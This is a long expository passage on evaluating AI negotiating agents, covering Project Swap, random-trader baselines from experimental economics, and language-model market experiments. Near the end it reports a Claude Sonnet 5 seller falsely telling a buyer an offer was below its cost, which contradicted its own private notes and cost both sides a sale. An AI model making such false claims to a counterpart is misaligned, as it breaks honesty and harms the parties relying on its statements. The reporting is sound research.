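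The agents did respond to their instructions. One negotiated throughout as an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, because its owner had asked for that. A model can therefore adopt a manner convincingly without getting different terms, so its tone isn't evidence that it has adopted a preference. The effect of asking prices may mean that agents take numbers more seriously than descriptions of character, or that people who asked for more had better things to sell.

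The employees were poor judges of how well their agents had done. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. They rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically. One employee's agent got him the same snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly but not the value of a second snowboard, which he had no use for.

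Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how accurately AI agents predicted people's preferences. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade on their behalf. Each employee also ranked ten books, and their agent ranked the same ten for them. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs of books.

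Ten books make 45 pairs, and the agents got about 27 right on average, while random rankings would get 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it leaves a lot of room for mistakes. The agents traded well with the information they had, and the market fell short of what was possible mainly because they knew too little about the participants. When Anthropic reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model again affected the negotiations more than the instructions did.

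A test with real people needs two scores, one based on the agent's ranking of the goods and one based on its owner's. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that its owner prefers a crime novel to a history book, and trades the history book for the novel. The trade is a success by the agent's ranking but a loss by the owner's. A tester who only asks how happy the owners are can't tell whether an agent interviewed its owner poorly or bargained poorly. Writing exact values into the prompt removes the risk of a poor interview, but the tester still has to check whether the agent acts on those values.

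### Checking that the values took hold

Chen and colleagues recommend varying a model's role, its payoffs and the wording of the game to see whether its choices follow the incentives. Testers can do this more thoroughly with models than with people, because they can repeat the same choice hundreds of times, each time with a fresh copy that has no memory of earlier answers. Four checks are especially useful for testing assigned values.

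The tester can offer A a choice with a dominant answer, such as four red chips or three. A has no partner to be fair to, so if it takes three, it has misunderstood its values or isn't acting on them. A harder version offers five red chips or three of each colour. The mixed bundle is larger and more balanced, but it is worth only 9 points to A, while the five red chips are worth 10.

To check whether A's preference comes from its instructions, the tester can give A the point values that B had and change nothing else. If A preferred red chips because of its instructions, it should now prefer blue ones. If it still chooses red, the preference came from somewhere else, such as the order in which the prompt lists the colours. But doubling all of A's point values shouldn't change any of its choices between bundles.

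In a role-reversal test, the same model plays the buyer in one run and the seller in another, and each time it gets a final offer that would leave it one point better off. For example, the buyer values an item at 10 and can buy it for 9, while the seller has a cost of 4 and can sell for 5. A model that accepts as a buyer but refuses as a seller may be following an idea of how sellers behave instead of its payoffs.

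**Refusal of loss-making trades.** A seller makes a final offer of 8 for an item worth 7 to the buyer, so a self-interested buyer should refuse. The tester can make refusing harder by having the seller ask for help and explain that its cost is only 2, so the sale would create a surplus of 5. A buyer that agrees is putting the total, or the seller's wishes, above its own assigned payoff. If the agents are assigned a shared goal instead, the buyer should accept, and one that refuses has failed to adopt the goal. The test works only if the trading software permits losses. Even then, passing doesn't prove that the buyer has adopted its assigned preference, since a zero-intelligence trader that is barred from trading at a loss also passes, though it has no goal.

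Some of these choices should come up during negotiations, because a model may follow its values when it answers alone and abandon them once a partner appeals to fairness. The payoffs and wording should also vary, so that a model can't pass by recognising a famous game. Chen and colleagues point out that changing the payoffs also reveals whether a model plays fair regardless of them.

The results of the checks affect how to interpret a cooperation score. Suppose two pairs of agents both end the chip exchange with 9 points each. The agents in one pair chose the five red or five blue chips whenever they were asked alone, so they knew what they were supposed to want but failed to reach the better deal. The agents in the other pair chose three of each colour even when asked alone. They never acted as if they had different preferences, so their 9 points are not evidence of how well they would trade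 if they did.

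## How much the rules of exchange achieve without intelligent agents

A market's rules can account for much of a high score. Economists measured this effect by replacing the people in a market experiment with programs that bid at random. These programs collected nearly all the gains from trade, as long as they never traded at a loss.

### The double auction

In an ordinary auction, buyers compete for what one seller offers, while in a double auction sellers compete too. Suppose the highest bid so far is 60 and the lowest ask is 75. A new bid has to be above 60 and a new ask below 75, so the gap narrows until someone accepts the other side's price. If a buyer now bids 80, the buyer and the seller who asked for 75 trade at 75, because the earlier quote sets the price. In many versions, the software then clears all other bids and asks, and the remaining traders start again.

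Vernon Smith developed this kind of experiment from an earlier one by Edward Chamberlin, who in 1948 let buyers and sellers meet at random and bargain in pairs. Prices in Chamberlin's market varied widely, and the traders collected only part of the possible surplus. Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, made every offer public and ran the market with the same traders for several periods of five to ten minutes each. Each buyer got a card with the highest price they could pay for one unit, each seller got one with the lowest price they could accept, and nobody saw anyone else's card. Traders raised their hands and called out offers. Once two traders agreed, the deal was binding and both sat out the rest of the period.

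In the first of these markets, the cards of the eleven buyers and eleven sellers ranged from $0.75 to $3.25. At a price of $2.00, six buyers were willing to buy and six sellers were willing to sell. Economists call this the competitive price, because the amount that buyers want matches the amount that sellers offer. None of the traders had enough information to work it out, but they soon came close:

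| Period | Trades | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $1.80 |
| 2 | 5 | $1.86 |
| 3 | 5 | $2.02 |
| 4 | 7 | $2.03 |
| 5 | 6 | $2.03 |

The cards alone didn't guarantee this. The buyer with the $3.25 card could have bought from the seller with the $3.25 card, the $3.00 buyer from the $3.00 seller, and so on. All 22 traders would then have traded within their limits without producing any surplus.

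Prices moved strongly towards the competitive level in eight of Smith's ten experiments. In one of the other two, every seller had the same cost of $3.10, which was also the competitive price. Selling at that price would have earned them nothing, and prices stayed about 20 cents above it. Smith later repeated this market with real money, and by the third period every trade was at $3.10. The five cents he paid for each trade was apparently enough to overcome the sellers' reluctance to sell at cost.

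The remaining exception came when Smith changed the rules so that only sellers could call out prices, as in a shop. In the first period, five buyers paid between $2.69 and $2.80, well above the competitive price of $2.25, and then saw others pay as little as $2.00. They refused high offers from then on, and average prices stayed below the competitive level for the next three periods. When Smith allowed buyers to make offers again, prices moved back towards the competitive level.

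### Traders that bid at random

These experiments left open how much of the result came from the traders and how much from the rules. Shyam Sunder came across a way to separate the two while teaching a course on computerised trading at Carnegie Mellon University. Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that students who had written trading programs wanted to compete against one by their teacher. He and Dan Gode wrote a one-line strategy that chose prices at random. A market of twelve copies of it was about as efficient as a market of students. They suspected an error and spent months looking for it, but none of the many bugs they found changed the result.

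Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, turned this into a controlled comparison. The random traders followed these steps:

1. Six buyers and six sellers each receive private values or costs for the units they may trade.
2. The software picks a trader at random to make an offer.
3. An unconstrained trader draws any price up to 200, with each price equally likely. A constrained buyer draws a bid between zero and its value for the unit, and a constrained seller draws an ask between its cost and 200.
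4. If the new offer meets or crosses the best one on the other side, the two trade at the earlier price, and the software clears the remaining offers.
5. The process repeats until 30 seconds have passed.

For example, a constrained buyer with a value of 110 might draw a bid of 95. If the lowest ask is 90, it buys at 90 and gains 20. An unconstrained buyer with a value of 60 might draw a bid of 150, accept an ask of 120 and lose 60. Neither kind of trader remembers past prices or tries to get a better deal.

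Business students traded under the same rules, but they had four minutes per period. According to Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, Gode and Sunder compared the three groups in five markets with different patterns of supply and demand. Duffy, in a survey that compares simulated traders with human ones, reports the average efficiencies:

| Traders | Average share of the possible surplus |
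|---|---|
| Random, unconstrained | 78.3% |
| Random, constrained | 98.7% |
| Students | 97.6% |

Preventing losses added about 20 percentage points to efficiency. Everything else the students could do, such as learning from past prices or waiting for a better offer, added nothing on average. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure and doesn't depend on the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

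The students did differ from the random traders in how they divided the surplus. Ladley notes that over successive periods the students' profits showed a weak tendency to move closer to what each would have earned at the competitive price. The random traders' profits showed no such trend, which suggests that the students' trend depended on memory or strategy.

### A market with four traders

A small market shows how traders can do so well without trying to. Two buyers value a unit at 10 and 6, and two sellers have costs of 4 and 8. The largest possible surplus is 6, which the traders get if the buyer at 10 buys from the seller at 4 and the other two don't trade.

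Suppose that nobody trades at a loss and that trading continues until no profitable pair is left. If the buyer at 10 and the seller at 4 trade first, the surplus is 6 and trading stops, since the remaining buyer won't pay 8. The only other outcome is that the buyer at 10 buys from the seller at 8 and the other buyer buys from the seller at 4. In either order, those sales produce a surplus of 2 each, or 4 in total. So efficiency is either 100% or 67%, however unintelligent the traders are.

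Random bidding makes the better result more likely. Suppose the software repeatedly picks one buyer and one seller. The buyer draws a bid between zero and its value, the seller draws an ask between its cost and 12, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask:

| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Surplus from the sale | Chance of a sale when they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 22.5% |
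| 10 | 8 | 2 | 5.0% |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 4.2% |
| 6 | 8 | −2 | 0% |

The pair with the most to gain has the widest range of prices that suit both, so it trades first about 71% of the time. If trading goes on long enough, average efficiency is therefore about 0.71 × 100% + 0.29 × 67% = 90%.

If unconstrained traders draw any price between 0 and 12, all four eventually trade. The surplus is then always (10 + 6) − (4 + 8) = 4, or 67% of the maximum, regardless of who trades with whom. Efficiency can also be negative. If the second buyer valued the unit at 1 and the second seller had a cost of 12, the surplus would be −5.

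### Which rules raise efficiency

Avoiding losses isn't enough to make a market efficient. In *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, Tubaro (2009) gives an example with buyers' values of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 and sellers' costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The largest possible surplus is 9 + 5 + 1 = 15. If the buyer at 10 buys from the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 from the seller at 7 and so on, each of the five sales produces a surplus of 1. Nobody makes a loss, but the total surplus is 5, so efficiency is only 33%.

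Sunder lists three ways a market can lose surplus. Traders may trade at a loss, fail to agree on profitable trades, or lose a trade to someone who has less to gain from it. Constrained traders are designed not to trade at a loss, and the trading rules reduce the other two problems.

Traders are more likely to reach agreement when they have more chances to make offers. If a buyer who values a good at 1 and a seller whose cost is 0 each draw a random price between 0 and 1, the bid is at least as high as the ask half the time, so a single round has an expected efficiency of 50%. If they have no rivals and can keep drawing, they eventually trade.

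Giving priority to better prices helps the item go to the buyer who values it most. Suppose one unit is for sale, one buyer values it at 1, and a very large number of rivals value it at b, where b is less than 1. A lottery would almost certainly give the unit to a rival, so efficiency would be close to b, which could be almost zero.

If the highest bid wins, one of the many rivals will almost certainly bid close to b. The buyer with a value of 1 therefore wins if it draws a bid above b, which happens with probability 1 − b. Expected efficiency is

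(1 − b) × 1 + b × b = 1 − b + b².

Efficiency is lowest at b = 0.5, where it is 75%. It is 91% both at b = 0.1, where the rivals rarely win, and at b = 0.9, where little is lost when they do. Sunder gives the same lower bound of 75% for markets with binding bids and price priority. The bound rises to 81% if sellers can make offers too and the market collects everyone's offers before matching the best ones.

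These are worst cases, in which many traders compete for a deal they shouldn't get. They show how changing the rules can change the result while the traders stay equally unintelligent.

### Do prices settle?

Gode and Sunder also reported that prices in their constrained markets approached the competitive level. Critics have challenged this claim more successfully than the efficiency result.

Cliff and Bruten (1997) simulated four patterns of supply and demand. As Duffy explains, the constrained traders' prices converged only in the pattern that Gode and Sunder had used. A random trader's price can fall anywhere in the range that suits both sides, so the average is close to the competitive price only if that price lies near the middle of the range. Suppose two sellers each have a cost of 4 and the only buyer values the unit at 10. Competition between the sellers should push the price down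 to 4, but random traders will usually agree on a higher price.

Cliff and Bruten's alternative, the "zero-intelligence plus" trader, has a target profit margin, which it adjusts in response to recent offers and trades. It reaches the competitive price more reliably in the other three patterns. So convergence in those markets requires some ability to learn, though not much.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that prices didn't converge even in the original kind of market. In their comparison, the typical standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53 for constrained random traders, 1.70 for experienced human traders, and 1.74 for a program that estimated from past trades how likely each offer was to succeed. They ask whether anyone would say the price of wheat had settled if buyers paid $624, $371 and $736 on the same day and prices varied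 similarly every day.

Part of the disagreement is about what convergence means. *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) explains why random traders' prices narrow within a period. In its example, the highest buyer's value is 140 and the lowest seller's cost is 30. The most profitable pairs tend to trade first, at any price between those limits. By the last profitable trade, the buyer's value may be 65 and the seller's cost 55, so the price must be close to the competitive range of 55 to 60. The next period starts with the full range again because the traders have learned nothing.

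This criticism of the price claim is fair, but it hardly weakens the claim about efficiency, because the price of a sale affects only how the two sides split the surplus. When an AI agent bargains on someone's behalf, though, its owner may care most about that split.

### Is refusing a loss already a form of intelligence?

A more serious objection concerns the rule that separates constrained traders from unconstrained ones. Gode and Sunder treated it as "market discipline", a limit the market imposes on traders who couldn't otherwise pay their debts. Gjerstad and Shachat reply that no real market could impose it. If a buyer has 50 in cash and values an item at 10, a market can reject a bid of 60 because the buyer can't pay, but it can't reject a bid of 30, because only the buyer knows that the item is worth just 10 to them.

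On this view, the rule is individual rationality, meaning that a trader accepts only deals that leave it no worse off. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the traders' behaviour was crucial to efficiency, because the unconstrained traders used the same double auction and did much worse. Duffy cites auction experiments in which some human subjects failed to meet even this standard, bidding more than an item was worth to them although they knew its value exactly.

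Sunder accepts that the rule against trading at a loss is a weak form of individual rationality, but describes it as "almost indistinguishable" from the limits that markets impose. A trader that refuses losses is still far from the profit maximizer that economic theory usually assumes.

Tubaro takes a middle position. Constrained traders make themselves better off but don't look for the best deal, so they are neither fully rational nor completely unintelligent. Tubaro also notes that each trader had to buy its most valuable unit first or sell its cheapest unit first, which takes some judgement and may have helped the most profitable trades happen early. Duffy agrees that this requirement seems to have been important, though it makes no difference if each trader has only one unit it can trade profitably.

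Tubaro's position fits the evidence best. The experiment shows that a double auction can work with very little from its traders, but it doesn't show that they can contribute nothing. In a test, AI agents should get credit for refusing a losing trade, as long as the software would have allowed the trade.

### Markets in which random traders do badly

The rules of exchange achieve less when traders have to learn, plan or guess what others will do. Brewer and colleagues designed a market in which the most profitable trades never ran out. Whenever a buyer used up a value, the software immediately gave the same value to another buyer, and it did the same with sellers' costs. Supply and demand therefore stayed constant, so the range of possible prices no longer shrank as people traded. Human traders still found the competitive price, without knowing that the software was recycling their values.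 Prices among constrained random traders didn't converge.

This shows that people bring something to a market that random traders lack, although it concerns prices and not efficiency. Efficiency did differ in another experiment, in which Van Boening and Wilcox (1996) gave all the buyers the same value and gave the sellers a cost that they had to pay only if they sold anything. If that cost is 12, a seller pays 4 per unit when it sells three units but 12 per unit when it sells only one. Whether it should sell at all depends on how many other sellers do, which it can't know in advance. Duffy reports that people were much less efficient in this market than in a standard double auction, and that random traders did significantly worse than people.

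This design is useful for AI tests. Its buyers all place the same value on the good, yet the market is harder than many in which every buyer has a different value. The difficulty comes from the sellers' costs and from having to anticipate what other sellers will do.

Values can also change over time. Suppose a share pays an expected 10 per period for five periods and is then worthless. It is worth 50 at the start, 40 after the first payment and 10 before the last. In experiments with such assets, prices among inexperienced traders usually start too low, rise far above the share's value and then crash. Gode and Sunder's constrained traders could not produce such a bubble, because they don't pay more than an item is worth.

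Duffy and Ünver (2006) created bubbles with traders that were only slightly more sophisticated. These traders could pay more than the asset's value, based their offers partly on the previous period's average price, and became less likely to buy as the end approached. The simulated prices resembled those of human traders, so a bubble doesn't require elaborate strategies. But Duffy and Ünver chose the model's settings to match the human data, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

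Random traders also depend on having many chances to trade. In the original simulations, they could keep drawing new prices until they made a trade. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this assumption and finds that avoiding losses is no longer enough to make a market efficient. The double auction still does better than the other sequential trading rules tested, so the choice of trading rule matters more. Compared with random bidding, learning raises efficiency sharply when traders can't redraw their prices but lowers it slightly when they can.

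All these results limit Gode and Sunder's conclusion without refuting it. Duffy says it is fairly easy to build a market in which people outperform random traders. In Duffy's view, the lasting point is that some markets can produce nearly ideal results even with barely rational traders, and researchers need experiments with both people and programs to identify them.

### Several goods

The result might depend on selling one good for money. In an exchange economy, agents start with several goods and swap them directly, as in the earlier example where one agent held 9 and 1 units of two goods and the other held 1 and 9. Gode, Spear and Sunder let random traders with different tastes and endowments trade in such an economy. According to Duffy, each trader calculated its marginal rate of substitution, drew a random bid below that rate and a random ask above it, and exchanged a small amount if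 a partner's offer matched. It then repeated the process from its new holdings.

Every exchange benefits both sides, so the traders become better off until they reach the contract curve, where no further exchange can benefit both. But they don't necessarily divide the gains as a competitive market would.

In the earlier example, trading at the competitive price would leave each agent with five units of each good. Random traders might instead stop when A has four of each and B has six. This is just as efficient, because no further swap can help both, but A's utility has risen only from 3 to 4 while B's has doubled to 6. At that point the two goods exchange one for one, so A began with goods worth 10 and ended with goods worth 8, in effect giving B a subsidy of 2.

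In *Learning Competitive Equilibrium*, Crockett, Spear and Sunder (2004) let traders notice such subsidies. Everyone starts the next period with their original endowments, and an agent that subsidised others accepts only deals that reduce its subsidy. Duffy reports a proof that they eventually reach the competitive result. The traders need to know only their own tastes and the exchange rate at the end of the previous period.

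The results for exchange economies therefore support the efficiency claim but further weaken the price claim. Agents that accept any trade that improves their position, however slightly, can exhaust the gains from trade even when their tastes differ. To get a competitive share of those gains, they need some memory and a willingness to refuse some beneficial trades.

Random traders can be less efficient when markets are linked. Bosch-Domènech and Sunder simulated supply chains in which middlemen who traded at random connected the producers to the final buyers. Efficiency was close to 100% with two, five or ten markets, as long as each middleman bought and sold a unit at the same moment. It fell when middlemen could hold stock or sell goods they didn't yet have.

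### Why tests of AI agents need a random baseline

These experiments expose a weakness in the argument that cooperation tests need agents with different preferences. Different valuations make gains from trade possible, but agents may be able to collect those gains without understanding each other or even trying to cooperate. A group of language models that reached 97% efficiency in Gode and Sunder's markets would have done no better than constrained random traders. A result of only 60% would be more informative, because something the agents did must have lost them surplus that random traders would have collected.

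A tester can find out how much the rules contribute by running random agents in the same market, under the same conditions as the models. If each model may send only ten offers, a random agent that sends thousands isn't a fair comparison. If the software allows losing trades, the tester should run both constrained and unconstrained random agents. In the market with four traders, constrained agents average 90% and unconstrained agents 67%, so a model that scores 80% beats only the unconstrained agents.

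A model may score slightly below the random baseline because it is holding out for a better price, not because it is uncooperative. Holding out is sensible for the agent's owner, but the group can miss a few trades as a result. The students in Gode and Sunder's experiment also scored slightly below the constrained traders.

Simulating random agents can also keep testers from seeing strategy where there is none. In earlier experiments with people, a price limit affected trading even though it was set above the competitive price, where it should have made no difference. Researchers attributed this to traders changing their strategies, but according to Ladley, five of the limit's seven effects also appeared in a simulation with random traders. Testers could make the same mistake when they see language models react to a new rule.

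In a market, a random baseline is informative only if the traders' valuations differ. If all four traders in the small market valued a unit at 7, trade would create no surplus, so efficiency would be undefined.

A test of cooperation may also need differences among the buyers and among the sellers. If both buyers value a unit at 10 and both sellers have a cost of 4, every sale produces a surplus of 6. Any traders that avoid losses and keep trading will reach the maximum total surplus of 12, whoever trades with whom. This market can show whether agents fail to agree on a price, but not whether they find the right partners. Values of 10 and 6 and costs of 4 and 8 are a better choice, because a profitable trade can then prevent a better one.

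Outside markets, a random baseline can be useful even when all agents value their payoffs alike. In the prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval*, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, two agents that each choose by coin toss average (2 + 0 + 3 + 1)/4 = 1.5 points. On *CoopEval*'s scale, where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, this is a score of 0.5. A model that cooperates about half the time, as GPT-4o did in most of the games, may therefore have no more of a tendency to cooperate than an agent that chooses at random.

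## What language-model agents do when their valuations differ

Several research teams have run markets and negotiations in which language-model agents with different values, costs or goals each pursue their own interests. The agents usually achieved only part of the possible gain. Many of the losses came from bargaining over price, which agents with a shared goal have no reason to do. Later model versions may behave differently from those tested.

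### Holding out for one more cent

Struski and colleagues rebuilt Smith's 1962 market with language models in place of people. They tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ran each model's market ten times for five rounds. If the buyer with the highest limit price trades with the seller with the lowest, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on, the first six sales produce surpluses of $2.50, $2.00, $1.50, $1.00, $0.50 and zero, which add up to the maximum of $7.50 per round.

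The market followed the usual double-auction rules, with a limit of 300 turns per round. On each turn, the software randomly picked an agent that hadn't yet traded that round. The agent saw its own limit price, the best bid and ask so far, and the history of offers. It could then make an offer or pass.

These are the averages over the ten runs:

| Model | Sales per round | Efficiency in round 1 | Efficiency in round 5 | Range over five rounds |
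|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2 to 3.8 | 47% | 67% | 36% to 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3 to 5.4 | 83% | 72% | 58% to 83% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 to 6.2 | 79% | 91% | 79% to 91% |

Only the GPT-5.4 mini market improved steadily, as Smith's market of people had. Even in that market, last-round prices typically differed from the competitive price by 11.7%, compared with 3.5% among people.

Much of the loss came from traders improving their bids and asks by tiny amounts. Suppose the best bid is $1.50, the best ask is $2.25, and the next turn goes to a buyer who can pay up to $2.75. The buyer could accept the ask and gain $0.50. It could also bid $1.51 and hope for a better price, but another buyer may then bid $1.52. If the traders close the gap one cent at a time, they need 75 turns, a quarter of the round, to make one sale.

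The vast majority of improvements were one cent. GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited until the gap between the buyer's and seller's offers had almost disappeared, and many rounds ended before they could trade. Gemini 3.1 Pro agents accepted offers when the gap was about 50 cents on average. GPT-5.4 mini's sellers were as stubborn as GPT-5.4's agents, but nearly 40% of its buyers' improvements exceeded 25 cents, which made a sale more likely.

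An agent that fails to trade earns nothing, so this behavior didn't serve the agents' own interests. The GPT-5.4 agents also didn't hold out consistently. Once one side of the market had made an opening offer, agents on the other side nearly always opened at their own limit price, where a trade would earn them no profit.

The instructions may have encouraged the waiting. Struski and colleagues told each buyer to buy "at the lowest possible price" and each seller to sell at the highest, without explaining how to weigh a better price against the risk of no sale. The 300-turn limit also lowered the scores. They acknowledge that a longer round might have produced more sales, but argue that a slow market is less efficient until it reaches the competitive price. They compared the models with people and with economic theory but not with random traders, so the scores don't show how much a trader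 without a strategy would have collected in 300 turns.

In the last round, GPT-5.4 mini agents made 6.2 sales on average, slightly more than the six that the best outcome requires. Most of the missing 9% must therefore have come from agents trading with the wrong partners rather than from missed sales.

If the experimenter had scored all 22 agents on the total surplus, the agents would still have had to find the right partners, since limit prices were private. But the price of a sale would not have affected their scores. They would have had no reason to wait for a slightly better price, so a test with a shared goal could not have exposed this weakness.

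### Knowing what the other side wants

If private values make bargaining difficult, revealing them might help. *Who Should Know What?* tests this with ten models in three settings: swaps of several goods, bargaining over one item, and a small double auction. Each agent has to maximise its own gain. The researchers vary only what it learns about the others:

- **Least information:** the agent knows only its own values or cost.
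- **Coarse information:** in swaps and auctions, it also sees how the others' values or costs rank. In bargaining, it learns that a profitable price exists.
- **Full information:** it sees the exact values and costs.

In the swaps, two agents exchange up to eight messages. Each starts with plenty of the good that the other prefers. Suppose A has three units of X and one of Y, while B has one of X and three of Y. A has a mild preference for Y, valuing X at 45 and Y at 55 per unit. B has a strong preference for X, valuing X at 95 and Y at 5. The agents could make either of these trades:

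| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 3 X for 3 Y | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| A gives 1 X for 3 Y | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The equal swap produces the largest possible total, but A does much better from the lopsided one. If A knows only that B prefers X, it can infer that equal swaps benefit both agents. If A knows B's exact values, it can also infer that B would gain from giving three units for one.

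The researchers score each negotiation with three measures. Q is the quality of the best acceptable proposal that any agent made, W is the quality of the final outcome, and L = Q − W is the quality that the agents identified but failed to secure. For example, if one agent proposes the equal swap but the agents settle on the lopsided one, Q is 100%, W is 67% and L is 33 percentage points.

Giving agents exact values rather than rankings alone hurt some models and helped others. GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gains fell from 97.7% to 90.8%, and GPT-5.1's fell from 97.2% to 88.4%. Claude Sonnet 5's share rose from 72.1% to 85.6%, and GPT-6 Luna's rose from 68.9% to 79.0%. Claude Sonnet 5 had more room to improve, and the extra information helped it propose better trades.

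GPT-6 Sol mostly used the information to claim a larger share. In markets where lopsided trades favoured B, its agents averaged 1.50 counteroffers per negotiation that raised their own gain but reduced the total, compared with 0.63 when they saw only rankings. As a share of the possible total, B's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points and A's fell by 22.5.

### The same information with a shared objective

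The researchers also added a mediator, a third copy of the model that proposed a trade and tried to maximise the agents' total gain. Each agent could refuse the trade. They tested four models on 30 markets, with and without the mediator. When the agents negotiated directly, all four models did better with rankings than with exact values. The mediator did best with exact values, and its proposals came close to the largest possible total gain.

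In the example with X and Y, a mediator that knows both agents' values has no reason to suggest the lopsided trade. The mediator had a different prompt and way of communicating, so its goal may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison suggests that testers who give agents a shared goal could wrongly conclude that more information always helps.

Exact values became more useful when there were more goods. In a set of markets with ten goods, exchanging all of each agent's plentiful goods obtained only 43% to 72% of the possible gains. Nine of the ten models did better with exact values than with rankings, and GPT-6 Sol hardly changed. GPT-5.1, which had done worse with exact values when there were two goods, rose from 63.8% with rankings to 80.4% with exact values. Good trades were harder to find among ten goods, so exact values helped agents find them more than they hurt by encouraging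 agents to demand more.

Agents could also learn about each other by talking. When the message limit rose from two to twelve, GPT-5.1 gained 30.6 percentage points when its agents started out knowing only their own values, compared with 2.8 points when they started out knowing everyone's. GPT-5.1's agents apparently learned what others wanted, which is what critics of tests with identical preferences want to see.

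### More agreements on worse terms

When two agents bargain over one item, the price doesn't affect the total gain. The researchers therefore scored agreements by how evenly they split it, using the formula

W = 4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)²,

where v is the buyer's value, c is the seller's cost and p is the price. Suppose v = 10 and c = 4. A price of 7 splits the gain equally and scores 1, a price of 9 scores about 0.56, and no sale scores 0.

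With four messages, full information raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70% to 93.3%, but the average score of those agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24. Similarly, with six messages, Grok 4.7's agents agreed every time, but sellers took 98.7% of the gain when they made the first offer and only 17.4% when the buyer did. However, seven of the ten models had higher overall scores with full information than with coarse information when agents had six messages.

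A low score here means the outcome is unfair, although the group as a whole loses nothing. The unfairness can still matter to an owner whose agent happens to speak second.

Some agents also acted against their own valuations. In 13 negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept an offer that would have left it worse off than no deal, and the software blocked the trade each time. In 11 of these cases, the model had written in its private explanation that it should reject the offer. One such buyer valued an item at 41.4 but tried to accept a price of 55. A benchmark that records only the final result would count these mistakes as ordinary failures to agree.

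In another negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost. The seller had just calculated a profit of 2.6 in its private notes. The buyer, which valued the item at 26.6, believed the claim at least in part. It finally offered 26, the seller refused, and they lost a sale worth 4.2 to the two of them combined. The researchers don't treat this case as proof that the seller intended to deceive. A seller that shared a goal with the buyer would have had nothing to gain from the false statement, whatever caused it.

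### Trades lost to incompatible prices

In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each submit one sealed price. The software pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and each pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The software rejects offers that would risk a loss.

Full information reduced the gains of nine of the ten models. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the exception. These five show how much the size of the loss varied:

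| Model | Gains with rankings | Gains with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The scores with rankings are impressive because each agent could choose a price only once. Random traders rely on repeated chances to score well, so the rules alone are unlikely to explain such high scores.

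Under full information, where agents knew each other's exact values and costs, sellers on every model asked for more above their costs, and buyers on every model but Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values. This can prevent sales that would benefit both sides. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 30, so both would gain at any price in between. If the buyer knows the cost, it may bid 40, and if the seller knows the value, it may ask for 70. There is then no sale, because the bid is below the ask.

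Q stayed above 99% for all ten models, so the software was pairing the right buyers with the right sellers. Almost all of the loss came from buyers and sellers whose prices didn't meet. Nine models also made fewer sales in markets where even the last profitable pair had a lot to gain.

The researchers then paired different models to see whether this happened only between copies of the same model. Each pairing used two of four rival Western models (Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.1), with one playing the buyers and the other the sellers. Full information reduced gains in every pairing, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

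These figures are less certain than they look, because the confidence intervals account for differences between markets but not for how much a model's answers would vary if it faced the same market again. All ten models also ran with low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have changed the prices they chose.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro in two auctions

Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in both double auctions. It reached 58% to 83% efficiency in one, and 97% or 78% in the other, depending on what its agents knew. It would be easy to conclude that the model trades better in small sealed auctions, but too many other things differed:

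| | Struski and colleagues | *Who Should Know What?* |
|---|---|---|
| Traders | 11 buyers and 11 sellers | 3 buyers and 3 sellers |
| Offers | Public, with up to 300 turns per round | One sealed offer each |
| Rounds | Five | One |
| Sale price | The earlier offer | Midpoint of bid and ask |
| Known about others | Past offers | Rankings or exact values |
| Values and costs | One fixed set | 30 different markets |
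| Reasoning effort | The model's default | Low |

Agents could fail in different ways under the two auctions' rules. In the longer auction, agents had to decide when to stop bargaining. They could run out of time by raising their bids one cent at a time, and an impatient seller could take a buyer who would have been a better match for another seller. In the sealed auction, agents couldn't run out of time this way, and the software paired them.

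The prompts set different tasks too. Struski and colleagues told buyers to seek the lowest possible price, while buyers in the sealed auction were told to maximise their expected payoff. Suppose a buyer values an item at 10 and thinks that a bid of 5 has a 40% chance of success and a bid of 7 has a 90% chance. The expected payoffs are 0.4 × (10 − 5) = 2 and 0.9 × (10 − 7) = 2.7. A buyer maximising its expected payoff would therefore choose 7 over 5, but a buyer that only wants a low price may bid 5.

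*Artificial Institutions* (2026) describes a cleaner way to compare market rules. Every market has four buyers and four sellers, and their values and costs are the same across markets, so neither payoffs nor group size can explain differences between markets. In its version of the continuous double auction, each agent acts only once per period and can accept an offer, make one or pass, so it cannot make a series of one-cent improvements.

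### Similar totals from different behaviour

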